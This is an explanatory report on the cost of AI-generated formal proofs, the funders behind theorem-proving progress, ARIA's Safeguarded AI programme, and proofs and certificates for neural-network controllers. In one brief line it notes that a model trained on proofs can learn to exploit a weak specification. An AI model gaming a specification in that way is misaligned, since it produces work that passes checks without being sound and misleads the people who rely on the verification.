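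Leaving out failures can make an unreliable agent look much cheaper than it is. Xu and colleagues stopped testing Amazon's agent running Claude Opus 4.8 after it had attempted 31 of the Why3 goals, because the test had cost more than $1,500. The 15 goals it proved cost an average of $32 each, or $480 in total, and the 16 failures cost the other $1,000 or so. A customer would therefore have paid more than $100 for each proof, three times the price in the table.

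Using DeepSeek's model, CoCo-Prover proved 285 of 300 generated goals. The successful proofs cost $116, or 41 cents each. None of the 15 failures can have cost much more than the $30 spending limit, so the full cost was at most about $566, or $2 per proof. With GPT-5.6-Terra, which failed on 32 goals, the maximum is about $4.50 per proof.

An agent's price also depends heavily on what people ask it to prove. The table lists AxProverBase at $12.60, but when Yao and colleagues ran it with newer models on problems about short functions, its average cost ranged from $0.39 to $3.45 on the problems that both it and CoCo-Prover solved. Some of the difference comes from the models and some from leaving out the hardest problems, so one can't assume that the $12.60 price applies to other projects.

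### Repricing seL4

Xu and colleagues did carry it over, to show why costs matter. They count about 70,000 proof goals in the verification of the seL4 kernel, and multiply by $12.60 to get about $0.9 million. The original proof took about 20 person-years, or $4 million at an assumed $200,000 each. Repeating their calculation with other prices gives very different answers:

| Price per goal | Taken from | Cost of 70,000 goals | Saving against $4 million |
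|---|---|---|---|
| $0.41 | CoCo-Prover with DeepSeek's model | $29,000 | 140-fold |
| $2.18 | CoCo-Prover with Gemini | $153,000 | 26-fold |
| $3.90 | AoA with GPT-5.5 | $273,000 | 15-fold |
| $12.60 | AxProverBase | $882,000 | 4.5-fold |
| $68 | Aleph | $4.8 million | None |

Machines break even with people at $57 per goal ($4 million divided by 70,000). But 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that a machine would probably need too. If we count only the 11 person-years spent on finding proofs, the break-even price is about $31 per goal.

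The lower prices seem more relevant to seL4, because its goals are small. The first proof had 200,000 lines, or about three for each of the 70,000 goals, and people spent an average of half an hour on each goal. A competition problem is a much larger task. If the 70,000 goals instead include all the theorems added to the repository since 2009, then each goal is somewhat longer. In that case people also spent far more than 20 person-years on them, and the table understates the saving.

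A larger problem is that the table assumes machines can prove every goal. CoCo-Prover with DeepSeek's model failed on 5% of its generated goals. If it did equally well on seL4, people would still have to prove 3,500 goals. The total cost would be

$132,000 + 3,500 × $57 × d,

where $132,000 is the maximum machine cost including failures, and d is how much harder the remaining goals are than average. If they are no harder, the total is about $330,000, and the saving is 12-fold. If they are ten times as hard, the total is $2.1 million, and the saving is less than twofold. Ten times is plausible, given that Aria's hardest Iris lemma took more than fifty times as long as the average.

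Making the machine free would barely change the second result, but halving the number of failures would save about $1 million. An expensive model that proves 99% of the goals could therefore be a better buy than a cheap one that proves 95%.

There is little direct evidence on how many seL4 goals machines can prove. A small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the project's proofs proved about half of 660 theorems. If people had to prove the other half of the kernel's goals at the average cost per goal, the total cost would fall by at most half. Current frontier models would probably do much better, since Opus 4.7 proved all of the Iris core, but they may have seen the seL4 proofs in training.

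Even a perfect score would only show that machines can prove goals that people have already stated. In the first stage, the seL4 team spent most of its effort on invariants, and had to discover most of them while trying to prove something else. Those discoveries shaped the goals that the calculation treats as given. The team also kept changing the code and the specification, and proofs of abandoned versions cost money too. Xu and colleagues find about 140,000 distinct goals across the project's history, twice the number they count in the verification itself. At $12.60 each, proving them all raises the bill to $1.8 million.

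So a reasonable guess is that repeating seL4 with today's tools would cost between a half and a fifteenth as much as the original. The 140-fold saving would require every remaining difficulty to cost little to solve.

### Whole projects

Comparing whole projects avoids the problem of choosing a unit, but it relies on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. With AI, Ilya Sergey took 27 working days to verify the component of the Move language that checks how programs borrow data. Without it, the work was estimated to take four to five times as long. Lean's developers reported this saving, and they have an interest in showing that their tool works well with AI. Still, the 27 days include the time Sergey spent supplying new proof strategies, which prices per proof leave out.

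The company Theorem claims a far larger saving for its project lf-lean. It used AI to translate the 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook, into Lean, with proofs that the translations preserve their meaning. Theorem says this took about two person-days and estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, about 350 times as long. Theorem's figures count labour but not computing.

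The difference between the two projects probably comes more from the tasks than from the AI. In a translation, one general definition of correctness applies to every statement, so people can write it once and leave the repetitive work to the machine. Sergey's project needed new ideas about how to prove the result. Many verification projects involve both kinds of work, and the repetitive kind will presumably become cheap sooner.

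Paradigm's AI agents built and verified the back half of its compiler for about $150,000, while Leroy's 3 person-years on CompCert would cost $600,000 at the rate assumed for seL4. This suggests a fourfold saving, but the $150,000 leaves out the people who supervised the agents. The comparison is also rough because the two compilers translate different languages and CompCert's original version was a complete compiler.

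These cases suggest savings of around fivefold where experts have to keep contributing ideas, but three projects with estimated baselines are too few to establish that. Nobody seems to have compared two similar teams verifying the same new system, one with AI and one without, and recorded all the labour and computing used. That experiment would be more informative than another price per proof.

### Whether prices will keep falling

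The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen sharply each year, but estimates of the rate differ widely. In a 2025 analysis, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attributed about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

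The disagreement affects how long customers would wait. The price of a $68 proof has to fall by a factor of 34 to reach $2. That takes a little over two years if prices fall fivefold a year, about a year and a half if they fall tenfold, and eleven months if they fall fiftyfold.

The evidence from theorem proving is thinner and more mixed. In Moalla and colleagues' tests, a newer model matched an older one on about a third of the budget. But when Xu and colleagues ran AoA on competition problems with two Claude models released about half a year apart, the average cost of a solved problem fell only from $1.50 to $1.40, even though the newer model used half as many tokens. With GPT-5.5, the same agent cost only $0.40 per solved problem, so a customer could have saved more by switching suppliers than by waiting for the next Claude model.

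Some current prices may also be temporarily low. Xu and colleagues paid $600 for subscriptions to run AoA, which they note was substantially less than metered use would have cost. Aria also ran on a subscription. If AI companies end these discounts, the same proofs could become more expensive for a while, even as the technology improves.

Prices are falling most clearly for the easier proofs. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs less than a tenth as much per output token as GPT-5.6-Terra. In CoCo-Prover, it solved more of the 300 generated goals than GPT-5.6-Terra for less than half the money. But on Vero's repositories, it solved 6 tasks, while GPT-5.6-Terra solved 23. A customer who needs every goal proved has to pay for a model that can prove the hardest ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

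## Who has paid for progress in AI theorem proving

AI companies paid for most of the models that have made proofs cheap, and donors interested in mathematics paid for much of the software those models use. Buyers of verified systems have mainly paid for tools that reason about programs and for proofs about their own products. So finding a proof would probably cost about the same today if those buyers had never existed. But funding alone can't show whether customers influenced this progress, because a company may build a prover hoping for customers it doesn't yet have.

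### Demand and technical opportunity

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether inventions follow demand or what science and engineering have made possible. Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand. He counted patents on equipment for particular industries, such as railways and sugar refining, and found that industries that invested more attracted more inventions. Differences in investment accounted for 85–92% of the variation in patents. Scherer (1982) explains in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* that many people can invent, they respond to profit, and a larger market offers more of it.

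Scherer repeated the test with patents from 443 large American companies and got a weaker result. Investment accounted for 54% of the variation, and an industry with twice the investment attracted only about 60% more inventions. He then compared the industries that produced the inventions. Their sales accounted for 24% of the variation in patents, and the figure rose to 81% when he also allowed for how rich a body of knowledge each industry could draw on. An extra dollar of sales in electronics went with several times as many patents as an extra dollar in mechanical engineering.

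This is consistent with Schmookler's theory that a few knowledge-rich industries do much of the inventing and that demand decides which problems they work on. If theorem proving follows the same pattern, AI companies would supply the theorem-proving ability, and buyers would influence whether anyone applies it to aircraft software.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the studies that credited demand with driving innovation and judged many of their conclusions invalid. Some studies defined demand so broadly that it included quite different influences. Others looked at which inventions succeeded commercially, which is bound to depend on demand, and drew conclusions about where inventions come from. Mowery and Rosenberg thought demand was necessary for innovation but not sufficient.

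Later work has not settled the dispute. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, found the evidence inconclusive. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, studied 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. Industries grew faster after a rise in innovation and patented more when their suppliers did, but growth in demand did not appear to drive innovation. Hötte warns that patents record radical inventions better than they show how people adopt and use them.

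The history of wind power suggests that customer demand doesn't always produce breakthroughs. Nemet (2009) found in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* that inventors filed far fewer highly cited wind power patents just as government policy was creating a multi-billion-dollar market. Manufacturers had already settled on one design, and inventors doubted that the policies would last long enough to reward several years of work. Research funding had also declined. Buyers of verified software might similarly pay for improvements to existing methods without bringing about new ones.

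The best theorem provers solve nearly every problem in the standard competition benchmark, which has no commercial use, but still fail on many statements about Rust programs. If buyers had driven the progress, we would expect provers to be best at the work buyers want done, and buyers' money to have arrived before the big improvements. The provers' results are only moderate evidence against the idea that buyers drove the progress, because competition problems are also shorter and models can learn from many more examples of them. A sudden change in demand would be a better test, since the technology would be the same just before and just after it.

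### The AI laboratories

Google DeepMind developed AlphaProof to do mathematics. Its main training run used 80,000 chip-days. At Google's rental prices of roughly $1 to $3 per chip-hour, an outside customer would have paid between $2 million and $6 million for that run, plus the cost of salaries and failed experiments. A large grid operator or aircraft maker could have afforded that, but none seems to have commissioned anything similar.

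The general models that have since overtaken AlphaProof cost far more to train, and their developers can recover the money from millions of users who never ask for a proof. Buyers of verified systems could perhaps have paid for a specialised prover, but not for these models. This is the main reason to think that cheap proofs didn't depend on those buyers.

Some laboratories do have verification in mind. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026) presents an open model trained to work in Lean, and describes human review as the bottleneck in both research mathematics and "mission-critical software". But the company's main test used contributions to a project that is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem:

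| Model | Cost of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral, two attempts | $36 | 26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $549 | 23.7 |
| Leanstral, sixteen attempts | $290 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,650 | 39.6 |

Mistral gives the model away and has built it into its coding agent, so it presumably hopes to earn money from programmers in general. It also released a stronger version for free, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*. A railway that needs a proof may benefit from this competition without paying for it.

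### Who paid for Lean

Lean began with a problem in software verification. Leonardo de Moura had created Z3, an automatic solver that helped Microsoft find thousands of defects in its programs. According to Lean's developers, Z3 was less useful for verifying whole programs, because after a small change to the code it could fail to find a proof it had found before. In 2013 de Moura started Lean to combine automatic solvers with proofs that people write step by step. Microsoft, his employer, had an obvious use for such a tool, so demand for more reliable software played some part in Lean's origin.

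Mathematicians then became Lean's most active users. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, challenged them to formalize a theorem of his that he still slightly doubted. A team led by Johan Commelin simplified the proof and verified it with only minor corrections. Projects like this helped build Mathlib, the library that AI companies later used to train their models.

The Lean FRO, a non-profit with 20 engineers, has been developing the Lean language since 2023. Its early backers included the Simons and Sloan foundations. Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, later gave $10 million to the Lean FRO and Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs the new Mathlib Initiative, announced the gift as support for AI in mathematical research, though it also hoped for uses in science, engineering and finance.

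XTX Markets is also the founding donor of a fund to advance "the pace and impact of math discovery" (Renaissance Philanthropy, *AI for Math Fund*). The fund's first 29 grants totaled $18 million, which the University of Cambridge calls one of the largest philanthropic commitments of its kind. Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets then added $13 million for another round.

Some of this money helps people who verify software. University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes a grant from the fund to build AI assistants for Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4. The fund's first call for proposals also listed synthesizing verifiable code among its interests. But the donors gave mathematics as their main reason, and none of them was buying a verified system.

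### Technology companies as customers

Amazon is probably the clearest case of a customer that pays for proofs and also helps improve the tools. Its cloud business depends on convincing banks, hospitals and governments that other customers can't reach their data. It uses automatic solvers to check who can access what, and one of its researchers reported in 2022 that it was running a billion solver queries a day. Its engineers have also used Isabelle to verify software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart, and built the Isabelle agent that Xu and colleagues compared with their own.

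Amazon uses formal verification for speed as well as to avoid failures. A proof lets engineers use a fast but complicated algorithm with less worry that they have made a subtle mistake. For example, Amazon protects privacy with random-number samplers from SampCert, which run more than twice as fast as those in a rival library for one common type of noise, according to Lean's developers.

Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt as its engineers rewrite it in Rust. Google is developing a way to write Lean specifications inside the documentation of risky Rust code, and intends AI agents to use this method. These companies count as safety-critical customers, since a security failure could cost them enough to justify a proof. Unlike a railway, they also build AI models, and some would presumably have built them anyway.

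A small program from Google shows how such a customer can improve the tools. Andres Erbsen, who works on formal verification there, wanted to use Lean to verify code for Intel-compatible processors, and found that it scaled badly. He reduced the difficulty to a program that reads a number b and copies it into a. It then repeatedly doubles a and subtracts b:

a := a + a
a := a − b

After each pair of steps, a equals b again, so the program obviously ends with a = b. But in Lean's usual framework, the time to prove this grew faster than the number of pairs. Lean's developers built a new framework, SymM, in which the time grew in proportion to the program's length, up to 1,000 pairs. An existing verifier had been about three times slower than Dafny, an established verification tool. After an intern moved it to SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

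People formalizing mathematics had little reason to notice this bottleneck. Lean's developers had another large software project in mind, a joint effort with the Signal messaging service and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's protocol and Rust code. They thought a project of that size would be "too slow and painful" without the new framework.

### Blockchains, defence and start-ups

Blockchain organisations have an unusual need for proofs because a thief who exploits a bug can take money within minutes, and the owners often can't get it back. The Ethereum Foundation has paid for Lean proofs about cryptographic software, and Paradigm spent about $150,000 on AI agents for Solidus. In 2021 Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano blockchain, gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre for formal mathematics.

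DARPA pays both for work that meets a customer's need and for work on better reasoning as an end in itself. Its PROVERS programme, which continues the work of HACMS, aims to let ordinary software engineers use formal methods on defence systems. Its expMath programme aims to speed up pure mathematics with AI.

Investors in prover start-ups are harder to classify. Harmonic, which says it is building "mathematical superintelligence", had raised $295 million by November 2025, and Axiom had raised $64 million. That is much more than the grants for Lean. In economic theory, demand can encourage invention before anyone buys anything, because investors expect to profit later. The investors' money therefore counts as market pull if they mainly expect the companies to sell verified software to banks or aircraft makers, but not if they expect them to sell general reasoning. A company raising money has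 good reason to suggest that it will sell both.

| Payer | Safety-critical customer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | No | They sell general models |
| Donors to Lean and AI for mathematics | No | They want faster progress in mathematics |
| Verification teams at Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Yes | Security failures would damage their own services |
| Blockchain organisations | Yes | Bugs can cause large, irreversible losses |
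| DARPA | In part | It wants secure military systems, but also funds pure mathematics |
| Investors in prover start-ups | No | They are betting on customers who may or may not need verified systems |

How the start-ups are labelled matters less than the amounts they have raised might suggest. Coding agents built on general models can now do most of what the specialised provers were designed for, so the start-ups are probably not the main reason that proofs have become cheap. They could still matter by turning the technology into products that an aircraft maker can buy.

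### The Pentium bug and automatic solvers

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Five entries were missing from the division circuit's lookup table. Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. The episode is close to a natural experiment, because it suddenly gave chip makers a much stronger reason to pay for proofs.

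Engineers check many circuits with SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true. To compare a new circuit with a reference design, they write a formula that is true only when the two produce different outputs from the same input. If the solver finds such an input, it has found a bug, and if it proves that none exists, the circuits agree on every input.

Early solvers guessed one value at a time and backed up whenever they reached a contradiction. Modern ones also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a rule against that combination. For example, if a solver guesses that A, B and C are all true and finds a contradiction that depends only on A and C, it records that A and C can't both be true. It then won't try that pair again with B false. In a formula with thousands of variables, a short rule like this can eliminate a huge number of cases.

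The Pentium bug doesn't seem to have caused this advance. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published it in 1996, but Marques-Silva had begun the doctoral research behind it before the bug became known. The older method of guessing and backing up dates from around 1960, when Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and others were trying to automate logic. The chip industry did influence the later research, since Marques-Silva's thesis was about problems in testing circuits, but this was an ordinary engineering need rather than a response to Intel's loss.

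Demand had a more visible effect on the work that followed. In 1999 Armin Biere, Edmund Clarke and colleagues showed how to search for bugs in a chip's first k steps by writing them as one formula and giving it to a SAT solver. Two years later, engineers at Princeton released Chaff, which was 10 to 100 times faster than earlier solvers on difficult problems, including some from processor verification. Much of the speedup came from careful engineering. Chaff checked a rule only when one of two chosen variables in it changed, so it spent far less time fetching data from memory.

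According to Hötte's summary, Vivien Walsh found a similar sequence in the chemical industry in the 1980s, where breakthroughs created markets and demand in those markets then encouraged smaller improvements. For solvers, even the smaller improvements made entirely new uses practical.

The bug's most direct effect was on theorem proving by experts. SAT solvers are poor at reasoning about multiplication and division, so chip makers needed other methods to verify circuits like Intel's faulty divider. AMD brought in theorem-proving specialists to verify division on its K5 processor. Intel hired John Harrison, who used his own proof assistant, HOL Light, to verify its algorithms for arithmetic. By the late 2000s, Intel was relying on formal verification instead of conventional testing for much of the Core i7's calculation circuitry.

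Chip makers had advantages as customers that railways lacked. They released new designs every year or two, and each contained many circuits to check. They could also use the same solvers, because researchers had agreed on a common file format for SAT problems. Chip makers therefore gave solver developers a steady supply of hard, realistic problems and a reason to compete on speed.

AI provers still benefit from this work. Solvers such as Z3 combine a SAT solver with methods for arithmetic and other subjects, and they inspired `grind`, a recent Lean command that fills in routine steps. Lean's developers argue that better commands like this lead to shorter proofs, which make better training data for AI. Chip makers therefore deserve some of the credit for today's low prices, although they were not trying to help language models.

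### ARIA's change of course

The British funding agency ARIA had to decide in 2025 whether customers' needs still justified building specialised AI. Dalrymple's original plan set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop machine learning for guaranteed-safe AI. ARIA had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, the agency cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model from the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had told colleagues that he would probably not select any team, and the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon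 by default".

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in a May 2026 thesis. The £18 million moved to the programme's open-source tools, which are meant to help many AI agents write, store and check formal models and proofs. One aim is to replace text files with structured data, so that agents can work on a proof in parallel and the system accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof. Another is to help people find hidden assumptions in a specification, because people will still have to judge the specification when machines write everything else.

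ARIA also dropped a planned second funding round for applications in the physical world, though existing projects continued. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI before such systems became widely available. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. The thesis also says timely international agreement on the original gatekeeper approach had become less likely.

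ARIA continued to fund applications after both changes. Its May 2026 call for proposals offered £20 million for cybersecurity projects, and the agency has since chosen eight with a total budget of £22 million. In each eight-week cycle, a project team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the project team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The thesis describes cybersecurity as the initial focus and names energy, transport and medical devices among the areas that could follow.

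*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) gives two reasons for starting with security. First, AI has become good at finding vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, and defenders can't install repairs as quickly as attackers can exploit the flaws. Second, AI has become better at proofs. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in a language for verifying Rust, and 27% in Lean. General AI progress is therefore both increasing demand for proofs and making them cheaper, which makes it harder to separate the effect of AI theorem proving from that of customer demand.

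Supporters of the general-AI view can point out that ARIA had the money, a safety motive and a competition already under way, yet decided that specialised AI was no longer worth funding. The agency's instructions to the new teams are consistent with that decision, since Ammann tells them to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on".

Supporters of the customer view can reply that ARIA still pays for tools and applications and wants customers involved. In its call, ARIA describes infrastructure operators' operational knowledge as "essential to getting specifications right" and treats their adoption of verified components as the ultimate test of the programme. The team on one earlier project interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its mathematical models.

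But the operators are advisers, and ARIA is paying. The agency estimates that preventing purely technical cyberattacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. That seems generous, because ARIA takes 30–40% of a very rough estimate of the cost of all cybercrime and assumes that a defence could prevent nearly all of that share. Even a hundredth of that value would far exceed ARIA's budget. But the benefit is spread over millions of organisations, so ARIA is in effect paying in place of a market that hasn't formed.

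ARIA's decision to cancel the competition also relied on a forecast. Dalrymple compared recent models with his earlier expectations and predicted that the trend would continue. He did not measure how much a specialised team would have added, and the cancellation meant that nobody would find out. ARIA could have tested the prediction by funding one team and comparing its system with general models on the same tasks. Later results with coding agents suggest that he was right about proof search, but they provide little evidence about the other abilities the original programme needed, such as building good models of a power grid.

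### Verification tasks as training material

Dalrymple suggested a way for customers to influence general AI progress without paying for the models. AI companies need new and difficult tasks to train on, and he thought a set of tools with worked examples, such as a verified firewall, could be "invaluable" to them. Models trained on those tasks would get better at using the tools, which would make the tools more useful to the next customer.

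Reinforcement learning gives this idea some support, because models learn most from theorems that they prove only some of the time. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward is

p(1 − p),

which is a rough measure of how much the theorem can teach. At p = 0.99 the variance is about 0.01, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.25, or 25 times as high. As models approach perfect scores on competition problems, those problems become less useful for training. Proofs about real programs could replace them, provided that the model sometimes succeeds.

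Proofs are harder to cheat on than tests, but a model can still learn to exploit a weak specification. A customer can help by providing a carefully checked specification, which automatically generated tasks may lack.

There is some evidence that AI companies value such material. Mistral AI kept access to Leanstral free or nearly free for a limited period, partly to collect realistic feedback and data for "the next generation of verified code models". Zhang and colleagues had some success training a small model on the seL4 proofs, which exist because people paid for a verified kernel. Dalrymple did not name a company that had agreed to train on ARIA's tasks.

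The contribution would be small compared with what AI companies spend. ARIA's whole budget for these applications is £22 million, or about $30 million, and much of it will pay for salaries and for running existing models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. ARIA's budget is about 3% of $1 billion.

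Counting tasks gives a similar answer. If each of the eight projects produced as many proof goals as seL4, about 70,000, together they would supply 560,000, equal to 0.7% of the 80 million statements AlphaProof trained on. That total is probably too high, since each project has only a few people and 10 to 15 months, although AI could help them work much faster than the seL4 team did.

A small share of the tasks could still have a large effect if the laboratories couldn't produce similar ones themselves. They can probably produce tasks for proof search by taking public programs, having a model write specifications for the internal functions, and using a proof checker to reject failed proofs. They would find it harder to reproduce a specification that grid engineers had argued over, or a processor model that its designers had corrected. Customers are therefore more likely to improve general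 models' ability to write specifications and describe systems than their ability to find proofs.

A laboratory could measure how much real customers' verification tasks improve a model by training two copies with the same amount of computing, giving only one of them those tasks, and testing both on unfamiliar systems from other industries. If the copy trained on customers' tasks did much better, early customers would be helping general AI progress even though they pay for very little of it.

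## Whether cheap proofs extend to AI systems acting in the physical world

Iris and seL4 consist of code in languages with exact definitions, so a proof about them needs few assumptions about the outside world. An AI system that runs machinery is harder to verify. Its controller may be a neural network, whose behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than written instructions, and people can know its surroundings only by measuring them. Because equipment fails and weather varies, developers can usually hope to prove only that the probability of harm stays below some limit.

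### A valid proof about an unsafe system

Suppose a controller keeps a cold store near its target temperature, and x is the current error in degrees. Every minute the controller halves the error, while open doors and warm deliveries add a disturbance w. The next error is

x' = 0.5x + w, with w between −1 and 1.

The goods spoil if the error goes beyond ±3. If x is within ±2, then 0.5x is within ±1, and adding w gives a number within ±2. A store that starts within ±2 therefore stays there, so the goods never spoil. This proof uses the same kind of reasoning as the loop invariant for the list program, and a language-model prover could easily produce it.

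Suppose drivers start propping the door open, and the disturbance sometimes reaches 2. A store with an error of 2 can go to 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3, and a minute later to 0.5 × 3 + 2 = 3.5. The goods spoil, but the proof is still valid because it covers only disturbances up to 1. No proof checker could have caught this, because the limit of 1 was an assumption about doors and deliveries.

If the disturbance can reach W, where W is at least 1, then by the same argument the error stays within ±2W, so the store is safe if W is at most 1.5. Somebody still has to find out whether the real disturbance ever exceeds 1.5, and better theorem proving doesn't help with that.

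### Certificates for systems that move

Control engineers often prove such claims with certificates. One kind is a barrier function, which separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. For the cold store,

B(x) = |x| − 2

is a barrier function. It is zero or less at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no disturbance up to 1 can take it from zero or less to a positive value.

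A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at its target. It is positive everywhere except at the target, where it is zero, and it falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Without disturbances, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for the cold store, because each step halves x and so cuts x² to a quarter.

Supermartingale certificates extend both ideas to systems that behave randomly. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, describe them as functions of a system's state whose expected value falls as the system runs. Their example is a robot 10 units from its target, which stops once it is within 1 unit. Each step takes it 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4, or 0.01 backwards with probability 1/4. On average, the distance falls by

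0.75 × 0.01 − 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.005

per step. The distance itself is therefore a certificate that the robot will arrive with probability 1, after an average of 1,800 steps.

A similar certificate can limit the probability of harm. Suppose a function is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the system may start, is at least β wherever the system would be unsafe, and never rises on average. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1/β. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with $1 in a game that doesn't favour him has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses such a certificate to show that a system has a probability of at least 1 − 1/β of reaching its goal without first becoming unsafe.

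For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the leading method as a search guided by counterexamples. Training adjusts the network until the conditions hold at many sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole state space, including between the samples, for violations. Any it finds are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that none exist. Because the verifier checks the final network, nobody has to trust the training, just as nobody has to trust a language-model prover whose proofs are checked.

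A failed search for a certificate is hard to interpret, because the controller may be unsafe or the training may have missed a certificate that exists. According to *Training with Hard Constraints*, developers often retrain the controller and search again, with no clear guidance on how to improve it.

The check takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every state. If a verifier divides each dimension into 100 parts, a system with two dimensions has 10,000 cells and one with six has a trillion. Real verifiers start with large cells and subdivide only where they must, but the number of cells still tends to grow steeply as dimensions are added. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's safety certificates covered nine control tasks with two to six dimensions. A detailed model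 of a national power grid would have thousands of dimensions.

Another problem in the competition requires a proof that a Lyapunov function works for a drone moving in two dimensions. To keep the mathematics simple, the researchers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore applies to a real drone only if the approximation is close enough, which the verifier doesn't check.

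### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Most of the leading tools calculate bounds on a network's output and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. Take a tiny network that computes

y = r(x) + r(−x),

where r leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds shows only that y is at most 2. If the verifier considers positive and negative x separately, one term is zero in each case, so y is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. A network with n units like r can require up to 2ⁿ cases, although good tools tighten the bounds first and need far fewer.

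This is cheap when it works. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The time limit averaged 141 seconds a problem, which costs about ten cents on a suitable cloud computer at roughly $2.50 an hour.

But the properties are a long way from a guarantee that an AI system is safe:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
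|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to the pixels of a given photo don't change its label |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of one brightness level in 255 |
| Predictors of power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | Small changes in demand don't lead to large violations of the grid's limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of aircraft states |
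| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state |

The largest network, which has been in the competition since 2022, has one of the weakest properties to verify. The networks whose properties must hold in every state have a few thousand parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, the general model that helped train a Lean prover in 2025, has 671 billion.

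Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the results are still modest. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such networks to classify small images. One labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the test images that the label was correct and would stay the same after a change of two brightness levels. For a version trained to withstand eight levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across the six networks, 5% of the checks hit the 1,000-second time limit.

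It is also hard to tell how quickly the field is advancing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. But the organisers have not yet introduced problems designed to track progress from year to year.

These tools provide weaker evidence than a proof assistant. The competition doesn't require them to produce proofs that an independent checker could confirm, although Ladner and colleagues hope it eventually will. In 2026 one established tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Most verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, so a borderline result may not hold when the network runs.

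General AI progress is already making verifiers easier to build. Stanley Bak and a colleague at Stony Brook University built one called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code. It came second, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

Developers may not have to verify the network itself, because Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for checking its outputs. Suppose a huge network can add heating or cooling u to the cold store, so that x' = 0.5x + u + w. A gatekeeper can permit any u that keeps 0.5x + u within ±1, since a disturbance w of up to 1 then leaves the error x within ±2. At x = 2, it can permit any u from −2 to 0. This calculation is equally short for a network of any size. But it relies on the same limit on w as before, so the guarantee now depends almost entirely on the world model.

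### The case against world models of open environments

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will soon have good enough models for the AI threats that matter most. He points to the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in its onboard software but had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. He cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

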